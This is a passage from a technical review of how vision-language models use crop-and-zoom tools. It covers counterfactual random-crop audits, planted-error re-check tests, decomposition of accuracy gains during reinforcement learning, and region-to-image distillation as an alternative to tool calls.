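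The means on V* differ a great deal between models:

| Model | Change after real crop | Change after random crop | Visual Evidence Gain | Calls with a gain within 0.01 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 56% |

For DeepEyes, a random crop produced 87% of the improvement that the real crop did. This is probably because the reading before the call is too low, since the model is made to answer just when it was about to ask for a crop. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in a similar measure of their own in *When Should a VLM Look?*. It is less likely that calling the tool makes DeepEyes much more inclined to the right answer whatever comes back, because its accuracy was the same with and without the tool. The low reading doesn't affect the Visual Evidence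 Gain, because g_before cancels out of the formula.

Mini-o3 and DeepEyes have similar average gains for different reasons. Most of DeepEyes' crops had almost no effect, while Mini-o3's had positive and negative effects that partly cancelled out. Mini-o3's average gain also fell during a run, from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gain depended mainly on confidence before the call. It averaged about zero when the gap already exceeded 0.95 and 0.55 otherwise.

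These averages depend on the questions as well as the model. On the 4K version of HR-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's mean gain was 0.036, less than a fifth of its value on V*. Mini-o3's was 0.030 and DeepEyes' was −0.011. Wang and colleagues emphasise that each model shows the same pattern on both benchmarks, which is fair, but the size of the effect differs between them.

The gain measures movement toward the correct answer, so a crop that misleads the model gets a negative value. On V* questions that Qwen3-VL-8B ended up getting wrong, the mean gain was −0.20. Those answers also depended on the crops, in the sense that the real crop moved the model further from the correct answer than a random one did. The size of the gain therefore matters more than its sign when measuring visual dependence.

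### Sorting rollouts into four groups

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to put each rollout into one of four groups. They apply the rules in this order:

1. A rollout without a tool call goes into the group No-call.
2. If the gap before the first call already exceeds 0.95, or if no crop in the rollout has a gain of at least 0.01, the rollout counts as Calling Without Looking.
3. If the model makes another call after its gap has risen above 0.95, or uses up all its calls, the rollout counts as Looking Without Planning.
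4. Everything else is Calibrated. The model was unsure, at least one crop helped, and it stopped in time.

The researchers chose 0.95 because a model above it has little left to gain, and 0.01 because they treat smaller changes as practically zero. They split the accuracy gain from the tool among the groups. A group's contribution is its share of rollouts times the average difference between accuracy with and without the tool on its questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the Calibrated group contains 20.9% of rollouts, and the tool raised accuracy on those questions by 36.2 points, so the group contributes 0.209 × 36.2 = 7.6 points.

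The table gives each group's share of V* rollouts, followed by its contribution in percentage points.

| Model | No-call | Calling Without Looking | Looking Without Planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% / 0.0 | 72.8% / −0.5 | 0.0% / 0.0 | 7.9% / +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% / −0.2 | 58.6% / +2.0 | 4.2% / −0.9 | 24.1% / +3.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% / −0.5 | 70.7% / −0.2 | 3.1% / −0.1 | 20.9% / +7.6 | +6.9 |
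| Mini-o3 | 10.5% / −0.3 | 34.6% / +1.9 | 9.9% / +0.6 | 45.0% / +3.3 | +5.5 |

In every model that improved, most of the gain came from the Calibrated group. The paper's title refers to this result, since an overall improvement makes the tool seem broadly helpful when a minority of rollouts produces most of the benefit. The result also held on the 4K version of HR-Bench, where the Calibrated group contributed 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8 points and 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0. Changing the thresholds made little difference, except that Mini-o3's Calibrated contribution on V* fell to 2.0 points when the researchers lowered the 0.95 limit to 0.80.

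For Qwen3-VL-8B, a fifth of the rollouts account for the entire gain. The gain is much less concentrated for Mini-o3, whose Calibrated group contributes 60% of the gain but also contains 45% of the rollouts. The tool raised Mini-o3's accuracy by 7.3 points on Calibrated questions, 5.9 on Looking Without Planning questions and 5.5 on Calling Without Looking questions, so the improvement hardly differed between the three groups.

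The grouping rules themselves concentrate some of the accuracy gain in the Calibrated group. A rollout can enter that group only if the model wasn't yet confident of the right answer and a crop then moved it toward that answer, so rollouts selected this way will tend to show a gain. The split still shows how many rollouts meet the description, but it is weaker evidence that the description explains the gain.

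The rules also misclassify rollouts in which a crop misled the model. A rollout with no gain above 0.01 counts as Calling Without Looking, even if it has a large negative gain, which means that the crop strongly influenced the model. On the V* questions that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, the best crop's gain in each rollout averaged −0.43. A fifth group for large negative gains would separate rollouts in which the model misread its crop, or cropped the wrong thing, from those in which the crop had little effect.

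### When the first answer was already right

The audit works best for searches. In a re-check, the first answer may already be right, and a good re-check then leaves it alone.

Suppose the lifebuoy is orange, and the model has correctly written that it is, with a gap of 0.97. It crops the lifebuoy, and the gap rises to 0.98. A random crop would have left the gap at 0.97, so the Visual Evidence Gain is 0.01. That is too small to distinguish this model from one that ignored the crop completely, which would have a gain of zero. Both rollouts would count as Calling Without Looking because the gap began above 0.95.

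This probably affects many rollouts. To check their labels, Wang and colleagues looked for explicit answers in what the models wrote before calling the tool. The model had already stated its final answer in about 58% of the Calling Without Looking rollouts and about 28% of the Calibrated ones. They see this as a sign that the calls were for show, but it is equally consistent with a model reading the photograph correctly and then checking its answer.

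Looking Without Planning has the same problem. If one crop is enough to determine the colour and the model takes another to confirm it, the second crop puts the rollout in that group. The extra call takes time and may well be unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the model failed to look.

A random crop is also the wrong kind of challenge for a re-check, because a patch of water contains no evidence against an orange lifebuoy.

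Peng and colleagues partly separate these cases with two comparisons for each call, using the probability of the correct option instead of the gap. They compare the probability after the real crop with the probability if the model answers at once, to test whether the look was needed. They also compare the real crop with random patches, much as the Visual Evidence Gain does, to test whether the model used the pixels. A confirming crop can then count as used but not needed if it leaves the model's confidence unchanged and a random patch would have lowered it.

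However, this only works if a random patch lowers the model's confidence. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, it rarely did when confidence was already above 0.95, since the average gain there was close to zero. Peng and colleagues also count a call as spurious unless it passes both tests, so their rates, such as 87.4% for DeepEyes and 40.7% for Mini-o3 on V*, include every harmless confirmation.

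### Studies that plant an error

A re-check has to change something if the earlier text is wrong. Researchers can make that text wrong by writing a false observation into the model's reasoning, or by changing the picture so that a true observation becomes false. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* takes the second approach by swapping the image.

*Seeing Is Not Checking* puts the error in the text by starting the model's reasoning with one false statement about the image, such as a wrong wall colour, and letting the model continue. The test covers 3,000 questions on natural scenes, charts and mathematics problems rendered as images. It counts only questions that the model answers correctly both on its own and after a true statement, so a failure can't be due to an inability to read the image. With a neutral opening sentence, accuracy on natural scenes was 94.3%, which rules out the insertion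 itself as the cause of the failures.

After a false statement, the ten models gave the right answer on 49.8% of natural scenes, 69.1% of charts and 77.6% of mathematics problems. On natural scenes, they gave the answer implied by the false statement 46.0% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 84.0% for Gemma-4-26B to 16.2% for ERNIE-4.5-VL. Confidence helped little, since models recovered on only 47.5% of the scenes where they had put more than 99% probability on the right answer beforehand.

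To test whether the difficulty came from the image, the researchers replaced it with a written description containing the same fact. On natural scenes that the models could solve from either the image or the description, recovery rose from 50% to 86%. The models could therefore overrule a false statement, but were much less likely to do so when the evidence was an image.

Recovery on natural scenes fell in all ten models when the planted false statement began with "Looking at the image". This is a problem for re-checks because a mistaken re-check typically leaves such a sentence in the context for later steps.

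Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after a false statement raised every model's recovery on natural scenes, by 2.0 to 15.1 points. But adding the same sentence after a true statement led some models to abandon the true statement, and on charts Kimi-VL kept only 77.6% of its right answers. A test with only false statements would count such a model's changed answers as successes, even though the model may reject any statement it is asked to check.

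Other studies bear on what to plant and how to score the result:

- The planted error should be as plausible as the truth. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) planted misleading reasoning and found that the occasional corrections often relied on general knowledge. In its example, a model might reject a false claim about a kite because kites usually fly high, which requires no look at the picture.
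- The error should be an observation, and not only a wrong final answer. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, deleting the statements of visual evidence from the old reasoning raised the share of answers that matched the current image by 43.8 points more than deleting other text of equal length. Deleting the final answer had a far smaller effect on the models' preferences.
- Scoring should not depend on an announced correction. *MagiC* (2025) plants reasoning steps that people have marked as wrong and has a judge look for the human correction in what follows. This would miss a model that silently uses the right fact.

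Even after correcting its answer, a model can revert to the old one. *Recompute or Reuse?* took runs in which the model had abandoned its old answer, deleted the model's new written observations, and let it continue with the picture still in context. The model returned to the old answer in 69.0% of cases. That answer appeared in 7.2% of matching runs that had never contained the old reasoning.

None of these tests uses a crop tool. *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Yin and Durrett, 2026) describes a training method that comes closest to combining a wrong answer with a returned crop. In its main task, the model has to point to a particular entry in a table or chart. The model proposes a position, and the software returns a 200 × 200 pixel crop around it, with a red dot marking the position. The model can then move the point or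 accept it.

To give the model enough mistakes to correct, the method stores failed runs, removes the step where the model accepted its wrong answer, and has the model continue from there. It trains only on the continuation. In new runs, it also leaves a random number of early turns out of the training signal. The model therefore practises correcting mistakes with less encouragement to make them first. Training encouraged such mistakes in Thyme and possibly in MIRROR.

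Before training, extra turns didn't help Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 8.8% on unfamiliar tables and charts with or without them. Ordinary GRPO with the same kind of returned crops raised the average to 73.2%, and the full method raised it to 78.4%. These figures suggest that practice on mistakes improves correction, but Tang and colleagues designed a training method, not a test of whether the model uses the crops. Showing that the corrections depend on the crops would require returning a crop with the dot in a false position and checking whether the model moves its point accordingly.

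### Planting an error before a crop

The same ingredients would make a direct test of a crop-and-zoom re-check. With the harbour photograph, it could go like this:

1. Edit the original photograph to make three versions, with an orange, a white and a green lifebuoy. Keep the question only if the model reads the colour correctly from a crop of each version.
2. Shrink all three until the model can still find the lifebuoy but can't tell its colour. The crop, taken from the full-size file, is then the only source of the answer.
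3. Begin the model's reasoning with the statement that the lifebuoy is orange, followed by a call that crops the lifebuoy to check.
4. Return the crop from the same version as the photograph and let the model continue freely. Take any further crops from that version too.
5. Record both the colour it reports from the crop and its final answer.

The three versions separate models that a single one would confuse:

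| Colour in the crop | Model that reads the crop | Model that repeats its text | Model that rejects whatever it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Orange | Orange | Another colour |
| White | White | Orange | Any colour but orange |
| Green | Green | Orange | Any colour but orange |

The orange version is the ordinary confirming re-check. The other two show what the careful model would have done if the crop had contradicted it, which a near-zero Visual Evidence Gain does not reveal. A model has to pass all three to show that its confirmations depend on what is in the crop.

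Three controls would guard against false conclusions. The first two follow Osaka and colleagues, who swapped stored image vectors in the middle of an answer. They first replaced the vectors with vectors from the same image and confirmed that every output stayed identical. They also recoloured an object that had no bearing on the count. The equivalent controls here would be to return an unedited crop that has passed through the same editing software, and a crop in which only the rail has changed colour. The third control would use a neutral opening sentence in place of the one with the planted error, to measure how often the model misreads the crop anyway.

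In this test, as in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, the model didn't write the planted statement, and it may treat its own errors differently. To avoid this problem, researchers could keep the model's own description of the orange version and swap in the white or green photograph and crop, as in the image-swap tests. This would take more work for each question.

### What could explain the unused crops

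Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning with outcome rewards causes the failures they found, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model used the crop or ignored it. Their audit can't test this, because the six models differ in their data, tools and training. Two of them, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, were trained with bonuses for cropping as well as outcome rewards.

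A proper test needs training runs that differ only in the reward. Peng and colleagues reported such runs in September 2026. Each run started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B after a cold start on Mini-o3's example searches and used the same questions and amount of computation. One run used only the outcome reward. Another used their CounterCredit method, which adds to the reward of a correct rollout for each call that passes both of their tests and deducts 0.05 for any other call.

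After the cold start, 88.2% of the model's calls on V* were spurious by the paper's definition. Training on outcomes alone lowered this to 82.1%, and CounterCredit lowered it to 31.4%. In this case, the outcome reward mostly failed to remove spurious calls that were already there. This fits the part of the hypothesis about identical rewards, but it points to the example traces as a source of the spurious calls.

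CounterCredit trains for something close to the spurious-call rate, so a fall in that rate was expected. The model's answers are more convincing evidence that the crops became considerably more useful to it. The researchers stopped each run after the first call and had the model answer. After CounterCredit, accuracy was 11.0 points higher with a real crop than with a random patch, compared with 1.7 points higher after training on outcomes alone.

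The 0.05 deduction is a drawback for re-checks, though, because a crop that correctly confirms an orange lifebuoy usually raises the probability of the right answer very little. The crop therefore fails the tests, and the model loses reward as it would for ignoring the crop. This kind of training is likely to make confirming re-checks rarer without making the remaining ones more careful. Training examples with planted errors give a re-check something to correct. *Seeing Is Not Checking* fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on demonstrations of comparing a false statement with the picture and recovering from it. Recovery on new questions rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, compared with 69.6% after training on the same questions with true statements. When the planted statement was true, the model still kept over 93% of its right answers.

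All of these results come from open models. Measuring Visual Evidence Gain requires token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide for o3. Replacing every crop only requires control over what the tool returns, so outsiders could run that test on a closed model if they operate the tool themselves. The planted-error test also requires writing into the model's reasoning.

The audit is also limited to cropping. Wang and colleagues propose returning text from another region for a tool that reads text, and a frame from another moment for a tool that selects video frames. It is not yet known whether models use those results more faithfully than they use crops.

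## Finding out where an accuracy gain came from

Training a model with a crop tool usually raises its accuracy, which can happen for two reasons. The model may have become better at reading the original photograph, in which case it would also do better with the tool switched off. Or it may now gain more from looking again. Comparing accuracy before and after training, with the tool on both times, can't separate these two causes.

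### Testing each checkpoint twice

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, propose a method called MED (Measure, Explain, Diagnose). They save the model at regular intervals during training and test each saved version, or checkpoint, twice on the same questions. In one test, the prompt describes the crop tool and the model may use it. In the other, the prompt mentions no tool and the model answers from the photograph alone. At any checkpoint,

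change with the tool = change without the tool + change in the gap

where the gap is accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it, and all changes count from the start of training.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had not been trained with a crop tool before, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. They used GRPO with only an outcome reward on about 15,000 questions, most of them from Thyme's and Mini-o3's training data. They tested both models on V*, both versions of HR-Bench, and the easy, medium and hard parts of VisualProbe, which Mini-o3's developers built. The table gives average accuracy in percent at the start and end of training.

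| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 48.4 → 63.4 | 53.0 → 69.3 |
| With the tool | 41.9 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 74.2 |
| Gap | −6.4 → +2.0 | +8.2 → +4.9 |

Both models became much better at answering from the photograph alone. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap (accuracy with the tool minus accuracy without it) also grew by 8.4 points, but about three quarters of that growth only undid the harm that the tool had caused before training. For Qwen3-VL, the tool added less after training than before, because accuracy without it rose faster than accuracy with it.

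Ma and colleagues also compute the tool's share of all the change during training:

S = A_gap / (A_free + A_gap)

A_free is the area between zero and the curve of tool-free change over all of training, and A_gap is the same area for the change in the gap. S was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. The formula counts a shrinking gap the same as a growing one. Qwen3-VL's gap shrank, so the tool's contribution to its improvement was negative at the end of training, and 0.22 is not the share of the improvement that came from the tool. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of about 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

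### Four ways the tool can change an answer

The gap is a net figure, and it can hide a lot of movement in both directions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about details in harbour photographs and gets 60 right without the tool. With the tool available, 14 answers change between right and wrong:

| | Model used the tool | Model didn't use the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without the tool, right with it | 8 (call gain) | 2 (no-call gain) |
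| Right without the tool, wrong with it | 3 (call harm) | 1 (no-call harm) |

Accuracy rises to 60 + 8 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 66. A model with six call gains and no harms would also score 66, and so would one with 20 gains and 14 harms. Developers of the model with 14 harms would do best to stop it from changing correct answers to wrong ones, which wouldn't improve the model with no harms.

The model's answer can change even when it never calls the tool, because the two tests use different prompts. The no-call terms cover these changes, and Ma and colleagues call the terms Schema Gain and Schema Harm, after the formal description of the tool (the schema) that they add to the prompt.

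Some of the call gains and call harms must arise in the same accidental way. If a model is about equally likely to answer "orange" or "white", almost any change of wording may switch its answer, and a call that happens to come before the switch will look like the cause. Such accidents should roughly cancel in the net gap, but they inflate both the gains and the harms. Running the tool-free test twice with differently worded prompts would show how many answers change because of wording alone.

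To find out why a term changes during training, Ma and colleagues write it as a product of three factors. For call gain these are

P(wrong without tool) × P(call | wrong without tool) × P(right | call, wrong without tool)

In the invented set, the model gets 40 questions wrong without the tool. It uses the tool on 20 of them and gets 8 right, so the call gain is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.08. Now suppose further training raises its score without the tool to 80, while it still uses the tool on half of the questions it would otherwise miss and gets 40% of those right. The call gain falls to 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04. The model uses the tool just as well but has fewer mistakes to fix, so a shrinking gap like Qwen3-VL's doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at cropping.

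### Fewer spoiled answers, few extra rescues

The largest change during training was in how often the models used the tool and got a question wrong when they could answer it without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL's error rate on these questions fell from 39.8% at the start of training to 4.4% by the end, and Qwen3-VL's fell from 15.7% to 6.8%.

The rate at which calls corrected a failure changed much less, rising from 9.7% to 13.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and falling from 41.1% to 36.6% for Qwen3-VL. For both models, the intervals at the start and end overlap. Ma and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches a model to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them".

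The rescue rate is hard to compare over time because the easier questions leave the set of failures as the model improves. On the questions that each model failed at the start, calls succeeded substantially more often by the end of training. But the model could by then answer some of these without the tool, so a right answer after a call is weaker evidence that the crop helped. On questions that the model still failed without the tool, calls succeeded hardly more often than before. This group is biased the other way, because it contains only questions that the model didn't learn to answer without the tool. The true change in skill with the tool probably lies between the two results, and Ma and colleagues' conclusion fits the hard questions better than the rest.

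Their set-up also limits how widely the conclusion applies. Each run allowed at most five model responses, enough for about four rounds of cropping before an answer. Mini-o3 kept improving with up to 32 turns on searches for small objects, and the tool may well contribute more in that setting.

### Training without the tool as a control

The test without a tool has a possible flaw, because practising on crops might also teach a model to read whole photographs better. MED would then count a benefit of the tool as an improvement unrelated to it. Ma and colleagues tested for this by repeating the training without the tool and changing nothing else.

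When tested without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL had an accuracy of 0.644 after training without the tool and 0.636 after training with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 0.678 and 0.681. Across all checkpoints, accuracy differed between the two kinds of training by an average of just under two points. Practice with crops seems not to have helped the models read whole photographs, and the questions and the outcome reward were enough to produce the gain.

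This makes a model trained without the tool a fairer baseline than the starting model for any claim about a crop tool. Qwen2.5-VL scored 65.4% when trained and tested with the tool and 64.4% when trained and tested without it. That one-point difference is within the noise, since the paper's two figures for Qwen3-VL's tool-free accuracy after tool training, 68.1% and 69.3%, differ by more. The audit found that DeepEyes scored the same on V* with and without its tool, which also suggests that the tool adds little accuracy.

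Qwen3-VL with the tool beats its no-tool version by 6.4 points, but the tool already gave it an 8.2-point advantage before this training began, which its earlier training with the tool can explain. When Ma and colleagues gave the tool back to the Qwen3-VL trained without it, its call gains and call harms had fallen in much the same way as in the version trained with it. Qwen2.5-VL, by contrast, almost stopped calling the tool after training without it, so it had hardly any call gains or call harms.

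A third version of the training added 0.1 to the reward for a right answer that used the tool. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool more often, both on questions it needed help with and on questions it didn't, and the gains and harms from using it both rose. The bonus mainly increased the number of calls, as the tool bonuses in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner did.

How researchers switch the tool off also affects the gain they measure. They could leave its description in the prompt and forbid the model to use it, which keeps the prompts more alike. When Ma and colleagues tried this on the two starting models, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points for Qwen3-VL. On V*, Qwen3-VL dropped from 82.7% to 57.1%. Measured against this prompt, the tool's benefit for Qwen3-VL would be 21.2 points, instead of 8.2 against a clean prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL, describing the tool accounts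 for nearly all of the harm that the tool did before training.

### Where the remaining failures come from

Ma and colleagues also read through the questions that Qwen2.5-VL, without the tool, got wrong both before and after training. On V*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard part of VisualProbe, the model still got 370 of these wrong when the tool was available, and it had used the tool on only 99 of those 370.

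Two of the researchers labelled all 99 failures in which the model called the tool. In 52 cases the crop was in the wrong place. In 37 the crop contained enough to answer the question, but the model still answered wrongly. In the other 10 the crop was in the right place, but the object remained too small or unclear. They also labelled a random 100 of the 271 failures without a call and judged that the model should have used the tool in 82 of them.

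If that sample is typical, missed calls make up about 60% of the 370 failures, misplaced crops 14%, and good crops that the model misread or ignored 10%. Rewards for the right region address only the misplaced crops. Getting the model to crop more often probably wouldn't be enough, because more than half of its calls on these hard questions missed the target, and the bonus for calling raised the harms along with the gains. The labels also depend on hindsight, since a person who knows where the lifebuoy is can easily say that the model should have zoomed in on it. Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier crop training, so Qwen3-VL's failures may divide quite differently.

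The 37 cases with a good crop but a wrong answer matter most for re-checks, because the model did look again at the right place. The count doesn't show whether it misread the crop or kept to what it had already written. Returning a recoloured crop, as in the planted-error test, would show which.

### Whether the rescued answers owe anything to the crop

The results so far suggest that the tool matters less than it appears to, but the call gains are evidence against this. Two doctoral students and Google's Gemini-3-Pro examined all 269 questions that the fully trained models got right with a call and wrong without the tool. Ma and colleagues counted a gain as matching human logic only if the students and Gemini both judged that the crop had helped. For Qwen3-VL, 174 of 187 gains passed (93.0%). For Qwen2.5-VL, 52 of 82 did (63.4%).

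When the tool corrects one of Qwen3-VL's answers, the crop nearly always shows what a person would have wanted to see. Most of the model's gains from tool calls therefore can't be accidents of wording, because if they were, many of the crops would show nothing useful. For Qwen2.5-VL, more than a third of the gains may well be such accidents.

However, the raters saw the correct answer and the model's whole response, and like the judge models, they couldn't tell whether the model had read the crop. The audit, which did replace the crops, found that the real crop made a large difference in a minority of Qwen3-VL's rollouts, which makes that model's gains more believable.

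A call gain doesn't always come from a re-check. MED compares two separate runs, so it doesn't record the model's answer just before it cropped. Of the eight call gains in the invented set, five might be searches, in which the model crops before naming any colour. In two others, it might write "orange", crop the lifebuoy and change its answer to "white". In the last, it might write the right colour before cropping because the new prompt made it read the photograph more carefully. Only two of the eight would then be corrections by a re-check. Re-checks that rightly confirm an answer appear in none of the four terms, since the answer was right in both tests. Measuring re-checks with MED therefore also requires recording the model's answer before each call, as TACO does in training.

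### Training on crops and answering without them

If most of the gain comes from reading the photograph better, one could train for that directly and drop the tool. *Zooming without Zooming* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Region-to-Image Distillation, which uses crops to write the training questions. The finished model then answers without cropping the image.

1. Software finds objects in a photograph and keeps boxes that cover only a small part of it, such as less than a tenth.
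2. A large teacher model receives only the enlarged crop and writes questions about fine details in it.
3. Teacher models answer each question from the crop several times, and the question survives only if their answers largely agree.
4. The software returns to the whole photograph and draws the box on it, so that "what colour is the ring?" refers to one particular ring.
5. A smaller student model practises on the whole photograph with the box drawn in, using reinforcement learning that rewards right answers. A filter removes questions that are too easy.

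In tests, the student receives the photograph without a box. The teachers see the detail clearly, so they make fewer mistakes than they would with the whole photograph. The student has to find the same detail in the whole photograph.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 74,000 such questions. The table compares the result with the original model, with and without its zoom tool, in percent.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Average with MME-RealWorld |
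|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tool | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with tool | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Distilled model, no tool | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 81.9 |

On MME-RealWorld, a broader benchmark of real photographs and documents, the tool added 2.6 points to the average and the training added 5.4. The distilled model was about ten times as fast as the models that crop, because it encodes one image and answers once.

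This comparison is between a model with extra training and one without it. SenseNova-MARS-8B, which was trained to use tools, averaged 80.4 on the same four benchmarks, 1.5 points below the distilled model, but scored slightly higher on V*, at 92.2%. The published comparisons don't include the distilled model with a zoom tool, which would show how much a second look still helps after the training.

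A separate question is how much of the gain comes from using crops to write the training questions. Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model on the questions from Thyme's reinforcement learning data. It averaged 66.1 over eleven benchmarks, compared with 62.9 before training and 68.1 after distillation. But they built one of the eleven, ZoomBench, with the same procedure as their training questions. Without ZoomBench, the averages are 65.4 for the starting model, 68.6 with Thyme's questions and 69.1 with the distilled ones. Training on Thyme's ordinary questions about small details therefore produces most of the improvement on the other ten benchmarks, which agrees with Ma and colleagues' control.

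The box seems to matter. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 questions, the average on six benchmarks was 70.9 with the box drawn on the picture, 68.0 without the box, and 67.8 with its coordinates written into the question. When the teacher wrote its questions from the whole photograph, the average was 66.9.

Unlike other benchmarks, ZoomBench supplies a crop containing the answer for each of its 845 questions, so a model can be tested on the whole photograph and again on the crop. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 37.9% on the photographs and 63.1% on the crops. After distillation, it scored 58.1% and 73.4%. The score on crops rose by 10 points even though a crop needs no searching, so about half of the 20-point gain on photographs goes along with better recognition of details that are already in plain view. The other half comes from the gap between the two scores narrowing from 25.2 to 15.3 points.

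A perfectly placed crop could still add roughly the remaining 15 points. In slides for the same work, Wei and colleagues write that tools are most valuable when an action brings "unpredictable information gain", and suggest that a model should answer in one pass by default and use tools only in such cases. Cropping the original image is one such case when the model has received only a shrunken copy.

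### Gains that appear only over several attempts

Most of this evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, a newer study from a residency programme at the AI company Prime Intellect, includes larger models. According to a Chinese-language news report, *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (杨, 2026), the study gives models a "visual harness", a set of tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring parts of the original image. It uses 2,000 questions from WorldBench, a benchmark whose makers revised each question by hand until leading models failed it.

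The researchers scored each model on pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@8, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in eight attempts. Without the harness, larger models had higher pass@1 but about the same pass@8. With the harness, pass@8 rose for four Qwen models with 4 to 397 billion parameters, but their pass@1 stayed level or fell slightly. As 杨 reports, the researchers take this to mean that the tools make it possible for the models to answer new questions, but that the models use them too inconsistently to benefit on every attempt.

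A simpler explanation could be that the tools only make the models' answers more random, which would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question with four options, and the tools make it choose at random. Its pass@1 on that question rises from 0 to 25%, while its pass@8 rises from 0 to 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. On questions it always got right before, the same randomness lowers pass@1 but barely changes pass@8. Together, these effects raise pass@8 and leave pass@1 about the same, although the model got no information from any crop. One way to test this would be to give the models random crops and count how many questions they solve at least once in eight attempts.

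That explanation doesn't work for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. At its highest reasoning effort, the harness raised pass@1 from 57.1% to 63.5% and pass@8 from 75.4% to 82.4%. Both measures rose from medium effort upward, and the model used the tools more as effort increased. Random variation can't easily raise pass@1 by 6.4 points, so the harness as a whole helped. But the scores don't show how much of the gain came from cropping and how much from measuring. In Han and colleagues' games, access to exact pixel values raised the score even when the model could already enlarge any region.

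The harness comparison is in effect MED's measurement at a single checkpoint, but it reports only the overall accuracy gap, without separating the gains from the harms. For the Qwen models, similar pass@1 with and without tools could mean that the tools changed very few answers, or that they corrected many and made as many others wrong. The rise in pass@8 makes the second explanation more likely. If so, these models resemble Qwen2.5-VL before training, when the harms cancelled the gains, and the easiest improvement would be to stop them from using the tools on questions they can already answer.
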